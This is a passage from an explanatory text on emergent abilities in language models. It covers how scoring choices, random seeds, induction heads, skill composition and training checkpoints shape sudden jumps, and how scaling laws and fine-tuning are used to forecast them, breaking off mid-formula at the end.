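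Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some jumps that remained under a gradual measure, which suggests that the choice of measure does not explain them all. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks at regular points during training. They plotted each score against the model's loss at that point instead of its size. The points for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model that had trained for long enough did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

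Scores on eight of the tasks improved from the start. On the other four, they were no better than guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and much less training, never did clearly better than guessing on any of the four.

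For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with measures that change gradually. One of these, the probability the model gave to the right option, showed the same threshold. Neither explanation from Schaeffer and colleagues covers this result, because the measure doesn't require every token of a long answer to be right or turn a small difference in probability into a right or wrong answer. The question format is probably not the cause either, because models improved from the beginning on a reading test with a similar format. Du and colleagues think the threshold appears because the exams are harder.

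The second measure was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in LaMDA. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right ones (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model can halve its score even if its answers still don't depend on the question. If each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and by that standard the models made none before the threshold.

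Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks. They infer from the low values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smooth improvement in score would mostly reflect smaller models becoming less confident in their guesses rather than better at the tasks. Wei and colleagues had noticed something related on three multiple-choice tasks, where the loss fell for both right and wrong options as models grew.

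Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by loss: an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This also explains how a threshold in size can arise from a smooth trend. Suppose the ability appears when the loss drops below η, and for a fixed amount of training text the loss follows

loss(N) = ℓ + (N₀/N)^α

where ℓ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The ability then appears once the number of parameters N exceeds N₀ · (η − ℓ)^(−1/α). Nothing about the loss changes abruptly at that size.

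Berti and colleagues describe the improvement after the threshold as abrupt, but Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs". With the gradual measures, the curve still bends from flat to rising, but it does not jump. Du and colleagues tested these measures only on the exams. A mathematics problem takes several steps and earns credit only for the right final answer, so the threshold on the two mathematics tasks could still come from the scoring. The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so nobody can use it to predict when a different model will start to pass exams.

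### Whole answers and predictions

Even where the measure causes the jump, the jump may matter to users. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's reply to the critics, gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23. The answer is 38, and a reply of 37 is of no use to that person, even if a measure would give it partial credit.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The jumps get gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Both descriptions are correct. Many useful tasks resemble the hurdle because they are chains of steps in which one mistake can spoil everything that follows.

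A coach who measures the height of each jump can estimate when the athlete will clear the hurdle. Wei accepts that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it allowed similar predictions for language models, but had seen no substantial evidence that one did. On all six BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, the loss improved in small models while the scores stayed flat, but this improvement did not indicate where the scores would begin to rise. The loss on a task does not always fall smoothly either, and it had a large kink on one of the six, which was converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

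A smooth curve is also easy to find afterwards. Participants in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, an online discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, noted that one can rescale any measure to make a curve look straight or bent. They thought the important claim about emergent abilities was that nobody could predict them. Windows on Theory adds that it is often unclear how to break a task into simpler parts until a model has solved it. The coach knows in advance to measure height, but for a new ability researchers may first have to discover what to measure, and any forecasting method depends on their finding it early enough.

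The explanation that the jump comes from the measure is strongest for arithmetic, where the parts of an answer are obvious and the formula roughly matches the scores. It is weaker for exams, and it doesn't by itself make the abilities predictable in either case.

### When the answer is one word

If larger versions of PEGASUS suddenly began to count up to six ships, the length of the answer would not explain the jump. A number word such as "six" can be a single token, and with L = 1 the formula p^L gives p, which rises as smoothly as the loss falls.

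But a program that outputs the most likely word can still turn a small change in probability into a visible jump. Suppose the correct word is "six". One network gives "seven" a probability of 0.36 and "six" 0.30, and a slightly larger one gives them 0.32 and 0.34. The output changes from "seven" to "six", although the loss on the correct word has fallen only from 1.20 to 1.08. PEGASUS probably compared whole sentences rather than single words, so the outcome would also depend on the rest of the sentence. Liu and Zhao reported the words without their probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether "six" was a close second or much less likely than the word chosen.

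This works for a single article, but on a test with a thousand articles, some would switch from "seven" to "six" at one network size and some at another, so the overall score would rise gradually. The score would jump only if most articles switched at about the same size. That could happen if the network's counting improved for all of them together, but then the cause would be a change in the network and not just the way it picks words.

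The curves in this debate also usually include only one fully trained network of each size, and changing the measure can't fix that weakness. Some experiments have found that two networks can score very differently even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. An apparent effect of size may therefore be chance variation between training runs.

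## Why an ability can appear suddenly in one network and not in its twin

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues at Harvard University (2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, to measure how much difference the seed can make.

### Hundreds of seeds

One of their tasks was addition. At each size they trained 200 networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task learnable, they had the networks write each answer backwards, starting with the last digit, and added markers to the input showing which digits belong together.

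In the other task, which the paper calls counting, the network writes out every whole number from a given start to a given end. Given "5, 9", it has to produce "5, 6, 7, 8, 9". Zhao and colleagues trained 250 networks at each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60.

At many sizes the networks fell into two groups. One group did well on the longer problems and the other did badly, with few networks in between. As the networks got larger, the successful group grew. This can look like a jump to anyone who trains only one network of each size. Suppose a successful network gets 90% of the long sums right, a failing one gets 2%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size:

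| Size | Chance that a network succeeds | Average score of many networks | Most likely score of one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

A developer who trains one network of each size has a 65% chance of seeing a single clean jump in score from 2% to 90%. In another third of cases, the score drops at least once from one size to the next. When two developers both see a single clean jump, it occurs at different sizes about two-thirds of the time.

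The measured results for addition look much like this. The most common score jumps at a certain size, while the average score rises more gradually. The share of networks that get more than 20% of the sums right also rises gradually, except for a sharp increase between two and three layers.

That exception matters because some networks are too small to succeed with any seed. On the number sequences, every single-layer network, whatever its width, was almost perfect at the training length but failed at twice that length. For addition, the successful group appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer. Most networks of that size still failed, so a curve based on one network per size can put the minimum size for an ability much too high.

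Requiring every digit to be right might itself have created the two groups, as Schaeffer and colleagues would suspect. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token. One bad digit determines this score too, but the measure has no cut-off that could turn a small difference into a large one. The addition networks still formed two groups. On the number sequences, the failing group was more spread out but still visible where the split had been strongest.

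On those sequences, the average score first fell and then rose as Zhao and colleagues made the networks wider. The successful networks kept improving, but for a while fewer networks succeeded. Without the results of the separate runs, extra width would have seemed to make the networks worse at the task.

### Eighty restarts of a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture.

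When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. When the share was 10%, the models split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or more. When it was above 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. The split therefore depended mostly on whether a model had learned to pick one of the options, and much less on what it knew.

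The loss on the exam answers also showed separate groups, and a statistical test found a probability of less than one in a thousand that a single group would produce such a pattern. The ordinary training loss did not show these groups, as its values for the 80 models formed a smooth distribution with a single peak.

With the 10% mixture, a larger Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around or above chance. But it went through the training data five times and the smaller model only twice, so size may not fully explain the difference. The 80 restarts shared nearly all their starting parameters, which makes them a weaker test than training from scratch.

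A network can also fail because it has learned a different rule. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right question begins with "Does", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, puts "Doesn't" at the front. Both rules fitted the question examples in training. With six layers and a suitable mixture of other sentences, most networks learned the right rule and scored 100%, while some that differed only in their random seed learned the simpler rule and scored zero. Networks with three layers scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently.

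### Induction heads

Zhao and colleagues compared only the networks' outputs, so their study doesn't show how the networks differ inside. The best-studied case is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tracks how these heads develop in 34 transformers.

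Suppose an article mentions HMS Campbeltown twice, and the network splits the name into the tokens "Camp", "belt" and "own". When it reaches the second "Camp", the following happens:

1. A head in an earlier layer has already added to every token some information about the token before it. The first "belt" therefore carries a trace of "Camp".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Camp", with these traces. It puts most of its weight on the first "belt", where the trace matches.
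3. The head raises the probability that the next token is "belt".

This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never appeared together in training, so the network is not looking up common phrases. The method lowers the loss because names and phrases often recur within a text.

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 after it, where it stayed in models of very different sizes. Some predictions got worse, however. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first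 "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The evidence that the heads cause the improvement is strong for small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed the heads from small models built only of attention layers, the models lost almost all the benefit of earlier text. Single-layer models never formed the heads, because the method needs two attention steps in a row. When a small design change let one head combine each token with the one before it, single-layer models improved too. For the largest models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time, sometimes based on only 15 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

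Induction heads form suddenly because their parts are of little use separately. A trace of the previous token doesn't help with this task until another head uses it, and that head has nothing to match until the traces exist. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) splits the process into copying the previous token forward, matching it, and copying the result to the output. In an artificial task, the experimenters made matching harder by adding more classes of items. The matching part formed later and delayed the whole jump, though copying to the output was no harder to learn.

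A sudden change can still come on schedule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the heads form after about

574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens, where B is the number of passages in each training step and C is the number of tokens in each passage. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, that makes about 46 million tokens. The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters closely, and model size made no significant difference. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the set-ups with three seeds each, the timing hardly changed.

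### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Other abilities appear at less consistent times. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Each size had ten sets of checkpoints, each from a different seed. They gave the models short prompts with one correct next token and looked for the first checkpoint at which that token was the most likely.

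In one test, the prompt contained a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, which the model had to supply. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned to do this, as did all ten with 410 million. At smaller sizes, some seeds succeeded and others never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability of the right digit stayed very low for most of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure and the answer was a single token, so neither a pass/fail cut-off nor a long answer explains the jump.

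Baherwani and colleagues then compared the attention patterns just before and after the jump. In the digit test, two heads had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy, much like the pair behind an induction head. Another prompt named Mary and John and then had John give something to someone, so the right continuation was "Mary". One head put much of its attention on "John" before the jump and on "Mary" afterwards.

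To test whether the patterns caused the jump, the researchers ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded its attention weights. They then ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, substituting the recorded weights in up to 16 heads without changing any parameters. With this causal intervention, the earlier model gave the right token a much higher probability, close to the later model's. Substituting weights in more heads strengthened the effect, so the ability did not depend on any single head.

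Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of its 143,000-step training run, so the intervention made the ability appear only slightly earlier. It shows that the earlier model lacked the attention patterns but must already have had everything else it needed to turn them into an answer. Abilities also appeared at different times for different prompts of the same kind, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise less steeply than the score for a single prompt.

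Baherwani and colleagues studied why attention patterns are hard to learn, using artificial tasks where they knew the right pattern. In one task, the network had to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depended only on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells in a row, the network learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right cells, it began to learn within about 100 steps. The slow part was learning which cells to attend to, and this took longer as the rows got longer.

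Networks with more heads learned these tasks faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so a network with many heads is more likely to find one early. If so, this would help explain why the chance of success rises with size in the experiments with many seeds.

It does not explain why induction heads formed at the same point in models of all sizes. Perhaps repeated phrases are so common in ordinary text that even a small network soon gets enough examples to learn from, while learning rarer patterns depends more on chance. Baherwani and colleagues found that even small models passed a simple test of repeated words early, but no one has shown that frequency accounts for the difference.

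### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

If abilities arrive suddenly, it may seem odd that the loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth curve is an average of many small jumps. In their theory, a network's knowledge consists of separate units called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a method of calculation. Networks learn the most useful ones first, and the k-th most useful helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has

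loss ≈ a + c · n^(−α)

where a is the loss that would remain after learning all of them, and c is a constant. With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum is useful about 25 times less often than the first. Going from 100 quanta to 1,000 removes about 60% of the loss above a. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the result is a scaling law.

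Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 small puzzles. Each input specified a puzzle and a string of 100 zeros and ones. The answer depended on whether three particular positions in the string held an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, generally the common ones before the rare ones, while the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers had chosen the puzzle frequencies to fit the theory, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not that language is made up this way.

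The evidence from language is less clear. In Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues take this to mean that most predictions depend on more than one quantum. That may be true, but this interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, because a sudden improvement counts as one quantum and a gradual improvement as several.

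Later papers have found other weaknesses. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of size on loss well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), the theory treats skills as independent of one another, and the quanta that researchers identify after training often do not correspond to skills a person would recognise. The basic picture still has some support. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues found sudden improvements, hidden by the average loss, on groups of examples, and that Liu and colleagues found that language models master component tasks before tasks that combine them.

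If counting ships is one such unit, it is a rare one, and learning it would change the average loss too little to notice. Repeating the same articles might not help a model learn it much. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which derives a scaling law from the theory, assumes that further passes over the same text add no new rare skills. If that is right, the number of different XSum articles with totals mattered more for PEGASUS than its many passes through them.

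### Abilities that need several skills at once

Counting ships may require several skills. The network has to pick out the ships' names, keep some kind of tally and turn it into a number word. If it lacks any of these skills, the number will usually be wrong.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, worked out what follows when an ability depends on several skills. Suppose a network has a chance p of picking up each skill in any one training step, independently of the others, and never loses a skill again. The chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

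(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, this gives:

| Training steps | Chance of having one particular skill | Chance of having all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 11% |
| 40 | 87% | 50% |
| 80 | 98% | 92% |

The formula resembles the one for answers of several tokens, but here the multiplication comes from the task rather than the scoring, so the formula applies even to one-word answers. The percentages can also be read as shares of networks that differ only in their seed. After 40 steps, half of these networks have the combined ability, although the average network has more than four of the five skills. Each network gains the combined ability when it acquires the last skill.

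To see whether real networks behave like this, Okawa and colleagues trained small image generators on images of circles and triangles, each red or blue and large or small. The training images covered four of the eight combinations. The networks learned shapes and sizes early, but until about the tenth pass through the data they made nearly everything red, the most common colour. Around the 20th pass, they could produce blue shapes that differed from a training example in one property. Around the 40th pass, they suddenly became able to produce small blue triangles, which differed in two properties.

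The score in this experiment was the product of the probabilities of getting the shape, colour and size right. Adding the probabilities instead gives a smoothly rising curve. Okawa and colleagues call that curve deceptive, because a red triangle is a failure when the request was for a blue one, even if its shape and size are right. But the product alone would have exaggerated the jump. Separate curves for shape, colour and size are more informative than either, because they show that colour was limiting the network's performance.

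A model can gradually gain the ability to combine skills, without a sudden jump. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that every piece of text calls for a random set of skills and that the loss follows the known scaling laws. Under these laws, making a model ten times larger, with ten times the data, roughly halves the part of its loss that comes from its own errors. They prove that the model then handles pairs of skills at least as well, by a conservative estimate, as it handled single skills before. After another tenfold increase, it handles groups of four that well. Since there are far more possible groups than any training text could cover, the model must be combining skills in ways it never met in training. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" for this gradual improvement.

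Whether a theory predicts a sudden jump in ability depends on how it defines success. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) counts a task as solved only when the model has linked every skill the task requires to all the others, directly or through a chain. Under that definition, the ability appears sharply as models grow.

A network can also make gradual internal progress before its score suddenly improves. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), transformers learning algorithms built up internal features while they still performed poorly, then rapidly mastered the whole task. This differs from the late generalisation that some networks show long after memorising their training examples, because these transformers also did badly on the training data until the jump.

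### Switching back and forth during training

The experiments with many seeds all used small networks. Even the largest Pythia model in them has fewer parameters than PEGASUS, and the Qwen models had only their last layers replaced. The image generators and the puzzle networks were smaller still. Researchers don't know whether the abilities of today's leading models depend as much on the seed, because training one of them dozens of times would be far too expensive. They can, however, compare checkpoints from a single training run of a large model.

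In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish checkpoints and training data. One test gives the model 32 solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that breaks the sequence. A model that continues the pattern answers 33 instead of the correct total. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

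Similar swings occurred when the examples in the prompt labelled favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". At some checkpoints the model followed the examples, and at others it went back to the usual labels. In a third test, the prompt gave about 90 facts about a historical figure but not the name. For one figure, the large model named the person about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards. On questions that required a further fact about the person, its score moved between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The test had only five questions per person, which may exaggerate the swings.

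Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Scores on ordinary tests stayed steady over the same checkpoints. The swings remained when the researchers compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of counting right answers. One more training step hardly changed the model's behaviour, so a single unlucky step did not cause the swings. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

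General methods and simpler patterns may compete for the network's limited capacity, and the text in each stretch of training may determine which prevails. In a first test of this idea, researchers continued training from one checkpoint on text that had favoured either the simpler pattern or working out the sums in the original run. The model settled into whichever behaviour the text had favoured, but the test covered only one kind of problem.

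Larger models relied on the general method more often. On some tests, the 7-billion-parameter version used the simple pattern throughout training, while the 32-billion-parameter version switched between the simple pattern and the general method. A checkpoint could do well on one set of film reviews and badly on another, so there was no single moment when the model became generally better or worse.

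These results limit what we can conclude from the Pythia experiments. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that once a model starts giving the right token, it will keep doing so, and confirmed this for their simple prompts. On prompts that suggest a wrong pattern, the assumption fails even after trillions of training tokens. The last checkpoint is also not always the best. Wen and colleagues gave two OLMo 3 checkpoints the same further training in mathematics and tested them on difficult science questions. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens got 36.3% right, and the one from 4.9 trillion got 29.8%.

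A twin of PEGASUS trained from a different random seed might have counted six ships correctly or miscounted four, and so might the same network a few thousand training steps earlier. Liu and Zhao's five summaries therefore cannot show how reliably Google's training method produces a network that can count.

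## Why scaling trends rarely forecast a particular ability

A large training run is too expensive to repeat, so developers try to predict its result from smaller ones. They mainly use scaling laws, fitting a curve to the losses of small networks and extending it to a larger size. But this curve predicts only the loss, not a particular ability. To forecast whether a larger version of PEGASUS would count six ships, a developer would have to predict the network's loss from its size, the probability of the word "six" from that loss, and a test score from that probability. Each of these predictions can be wrong.

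### From size to loss

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large network with unlimited text, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353 for C4, a large collection of web pages.

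For a network with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the second term is 0.155 and the third is 0.154, so the predicted loss is 2.18. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger network. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the network assigns to the correct tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Predicted loss | Average probability of the right token |
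|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.56 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.18 | 11% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.01 | 13% |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.39 and the second by only 0.17.

Such predictions can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI very closely forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI used a simpler formula, loss = aC^b + c, where C is the amount of computation. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and made the forecast shortly after the main run began.

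Other extrapolations have been less accurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, a 2026 paper, tested the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues on larger training runs and found that its errors grew with the difference in computation between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicted. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the inaccuracy to the settings that developers choose before training, such as how far each step shifts the parameters. They fitted scaling laws to networks with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not detect a law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small networks are the most sensitive to these settings, with 8% of combinations coming close to the best achievable loss at 4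 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

Distant extrapolation is risky even with careful tuning, because small runs provide little information about E. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs and found that the one that did better in the experiments stayed ahead at larger sizes if both curves had the same E, but the other eventually overtook it if each curve had its own.

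### From average loss to one skill

Even a perfect forecast of the loss could fail to show that a network will learn to count, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and counting may decide only one token in 100,000. If a network goes from guessing to counting almost perfectly, raising the probability of the right number from 0.25 to 0.95, the loss on that token falls from 1.39 to 0.05. The average loss falls by only 0.000013, which is too little to see in the loss curve. By the formula for C4, a network with 10 billion parameters would gain as much from another 2.4 million parameters, an increase of 0.02%.

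Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues described this early on in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They wrote that any one task is a "tiny slice" of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. They compared performance on a single task to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. One of their examples was DeepMind's Gopher. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on the MMLU exam, where guessing gives 25%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

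The link between loss and ability also depends on the text used to measure the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared how well models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions in a conversation. At a given loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama did better. When loss was measured on computer code instead, the order reversed.

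The link between loss and ability is much tighter when the training text stays the same. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes did equally well at the same loss, and Lourie and colleagues (2026), citing earlier work, report that this also holds for different designs. Developers can use this to choose between two designs, since the one that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach any ability. But they can't use it to predict the loss at which a new ability will appear.

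### From probability to score

The last step is from the probability of the right answer to a score. For answers of several tokens, the formula p^L already shows how smooth progress can produce a steep rise. Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

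A model usually gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct option the highest probability. Suppose there are four options and the correct one has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. Predicting whether it gets the question right therefore requires forecasting both the probability of the correct option and how the rest divides among the wrong ones.

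A larger model can give the correct answer more probability and still miss a question that a smaller model got right. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.010 and the most probable wrong option 0.008, with almost all the rest on words that are not options. A larger model, better at recognising what kind of answer belongs there, might give them 0.05 and 0.07. The correct option is now five times as probable, but the larger model picks the wrong one.

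Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of public models on twelve multiple-choice tests and measured how closely the score on each question followed the amount of training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability correlated with computation at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong lowered it further. The Brier score, which had made some jumps disappear in the 2023 paper on emergent abilities as a "mirage", did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

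Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. A shift of probability between two wrong options can change the answer on one question and have no effect on another, so the effects need not cancel. Forecasting every wrong option separately is also difficult. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for the same probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. All of this evidence comes from correlations within existing models of up to 13 billion parameters. It explains why forecasts are difficult but doesn't measure how far off an actual forecast would be.

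### How many tasks follow a curve

A 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often these difficulties matter in practice. They used another group's results from testing language models of many sizes on 46 tasks, and checked whether the scores on each task followed a simple curve when plotted against a measure of loss. The scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, had no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

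The 39% depends on how researchers run the tests. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in the original experiments but followed a clean curve when another group used more answer options and a different prompt. On a set of yes/no questions, this time the second group's results had no trend, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some tasks that look unpredictable may therefore only need better experiments. Lourie and colleagues compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until people learned how. For now, a developer can't assume that a new task belongs to the predictable 39%.

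### What OpenAI could and could not predict about GPT-4

OpenAI also forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, writing short programs in the language Python. The test, HumanEval, describes a function and checks whether the model's code works. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, OpenAI fitted the curve

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are positive constants. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. They were accurate for five groups, while on the easiest one GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

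This was a real forecast, made with a large lead. But the formula applies only to problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts, since the logarithm of a pass rate of zero is undefined. The small models could therefore already do a little of what OpenAI was forecasting. The problems also weren't multiple choice, so there were no wrong options to compete with the right answer. Berti and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not published the details of its method.

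On another task, hindsight neglect, extrapolating from smaller models gave the wrong direction of change. The task comes from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and it requires the model to decide whether a bet was worth taking. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20 loses $88 on average, so taking it is a bad decision even if the person happens to win. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the prompt contains solved examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, followed by a question in which a good bet loses or a bad one wins. The examples all fit the rule "winners decided well", but a model that applies this rule to the question gets it wrong.

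OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company doesn't report a forecast of GPT-4's performance on the task, but anyone who had extended the curve would have expected it to do worse than the earlier models.

### Fine-tuning and hints

When every small model scores zero or no better than guessing, there is no trend to extend to larger models. One way around this is to help the small models until they succeed, then work out what would happen without the help.

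Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning as the help. They noticed that a model fine-tuned on a task begins to beat guessing at a higher loss than one that gets only a few examples in its prompt. The more fine-tuning examples it gets, the earlier this happens. They described the point at which the ability appears as

threshold loss = k · (log D)^α + c

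where D is now the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and c are constants. After fitting the curve to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. That gave a forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues made their forecasts from a model with 3 billion parameters at various stages of training, then checked them against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. How far ahead they could predict was less impressive. They could forecast success on MMLU and school mathematics problems from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed, but the other two tests required about half. An error of 0.1 can also correspond to a large difference in computation. By the formula for C4, lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2.08 takes nine times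 as much, although most of the errors were well below 0.1.

They also made a forecast for a set of hard programming problems. Meta's Llama 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of these problems. The researchers expected the ability to appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to test this on.

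In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give the help during the test. In one version, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. In another, it includes the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model, which has the solution, influences the choice of each token. The researchers vary the amount of help, H, and fit a single formula to all the results:

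accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l) · σ(aC + bH + c))

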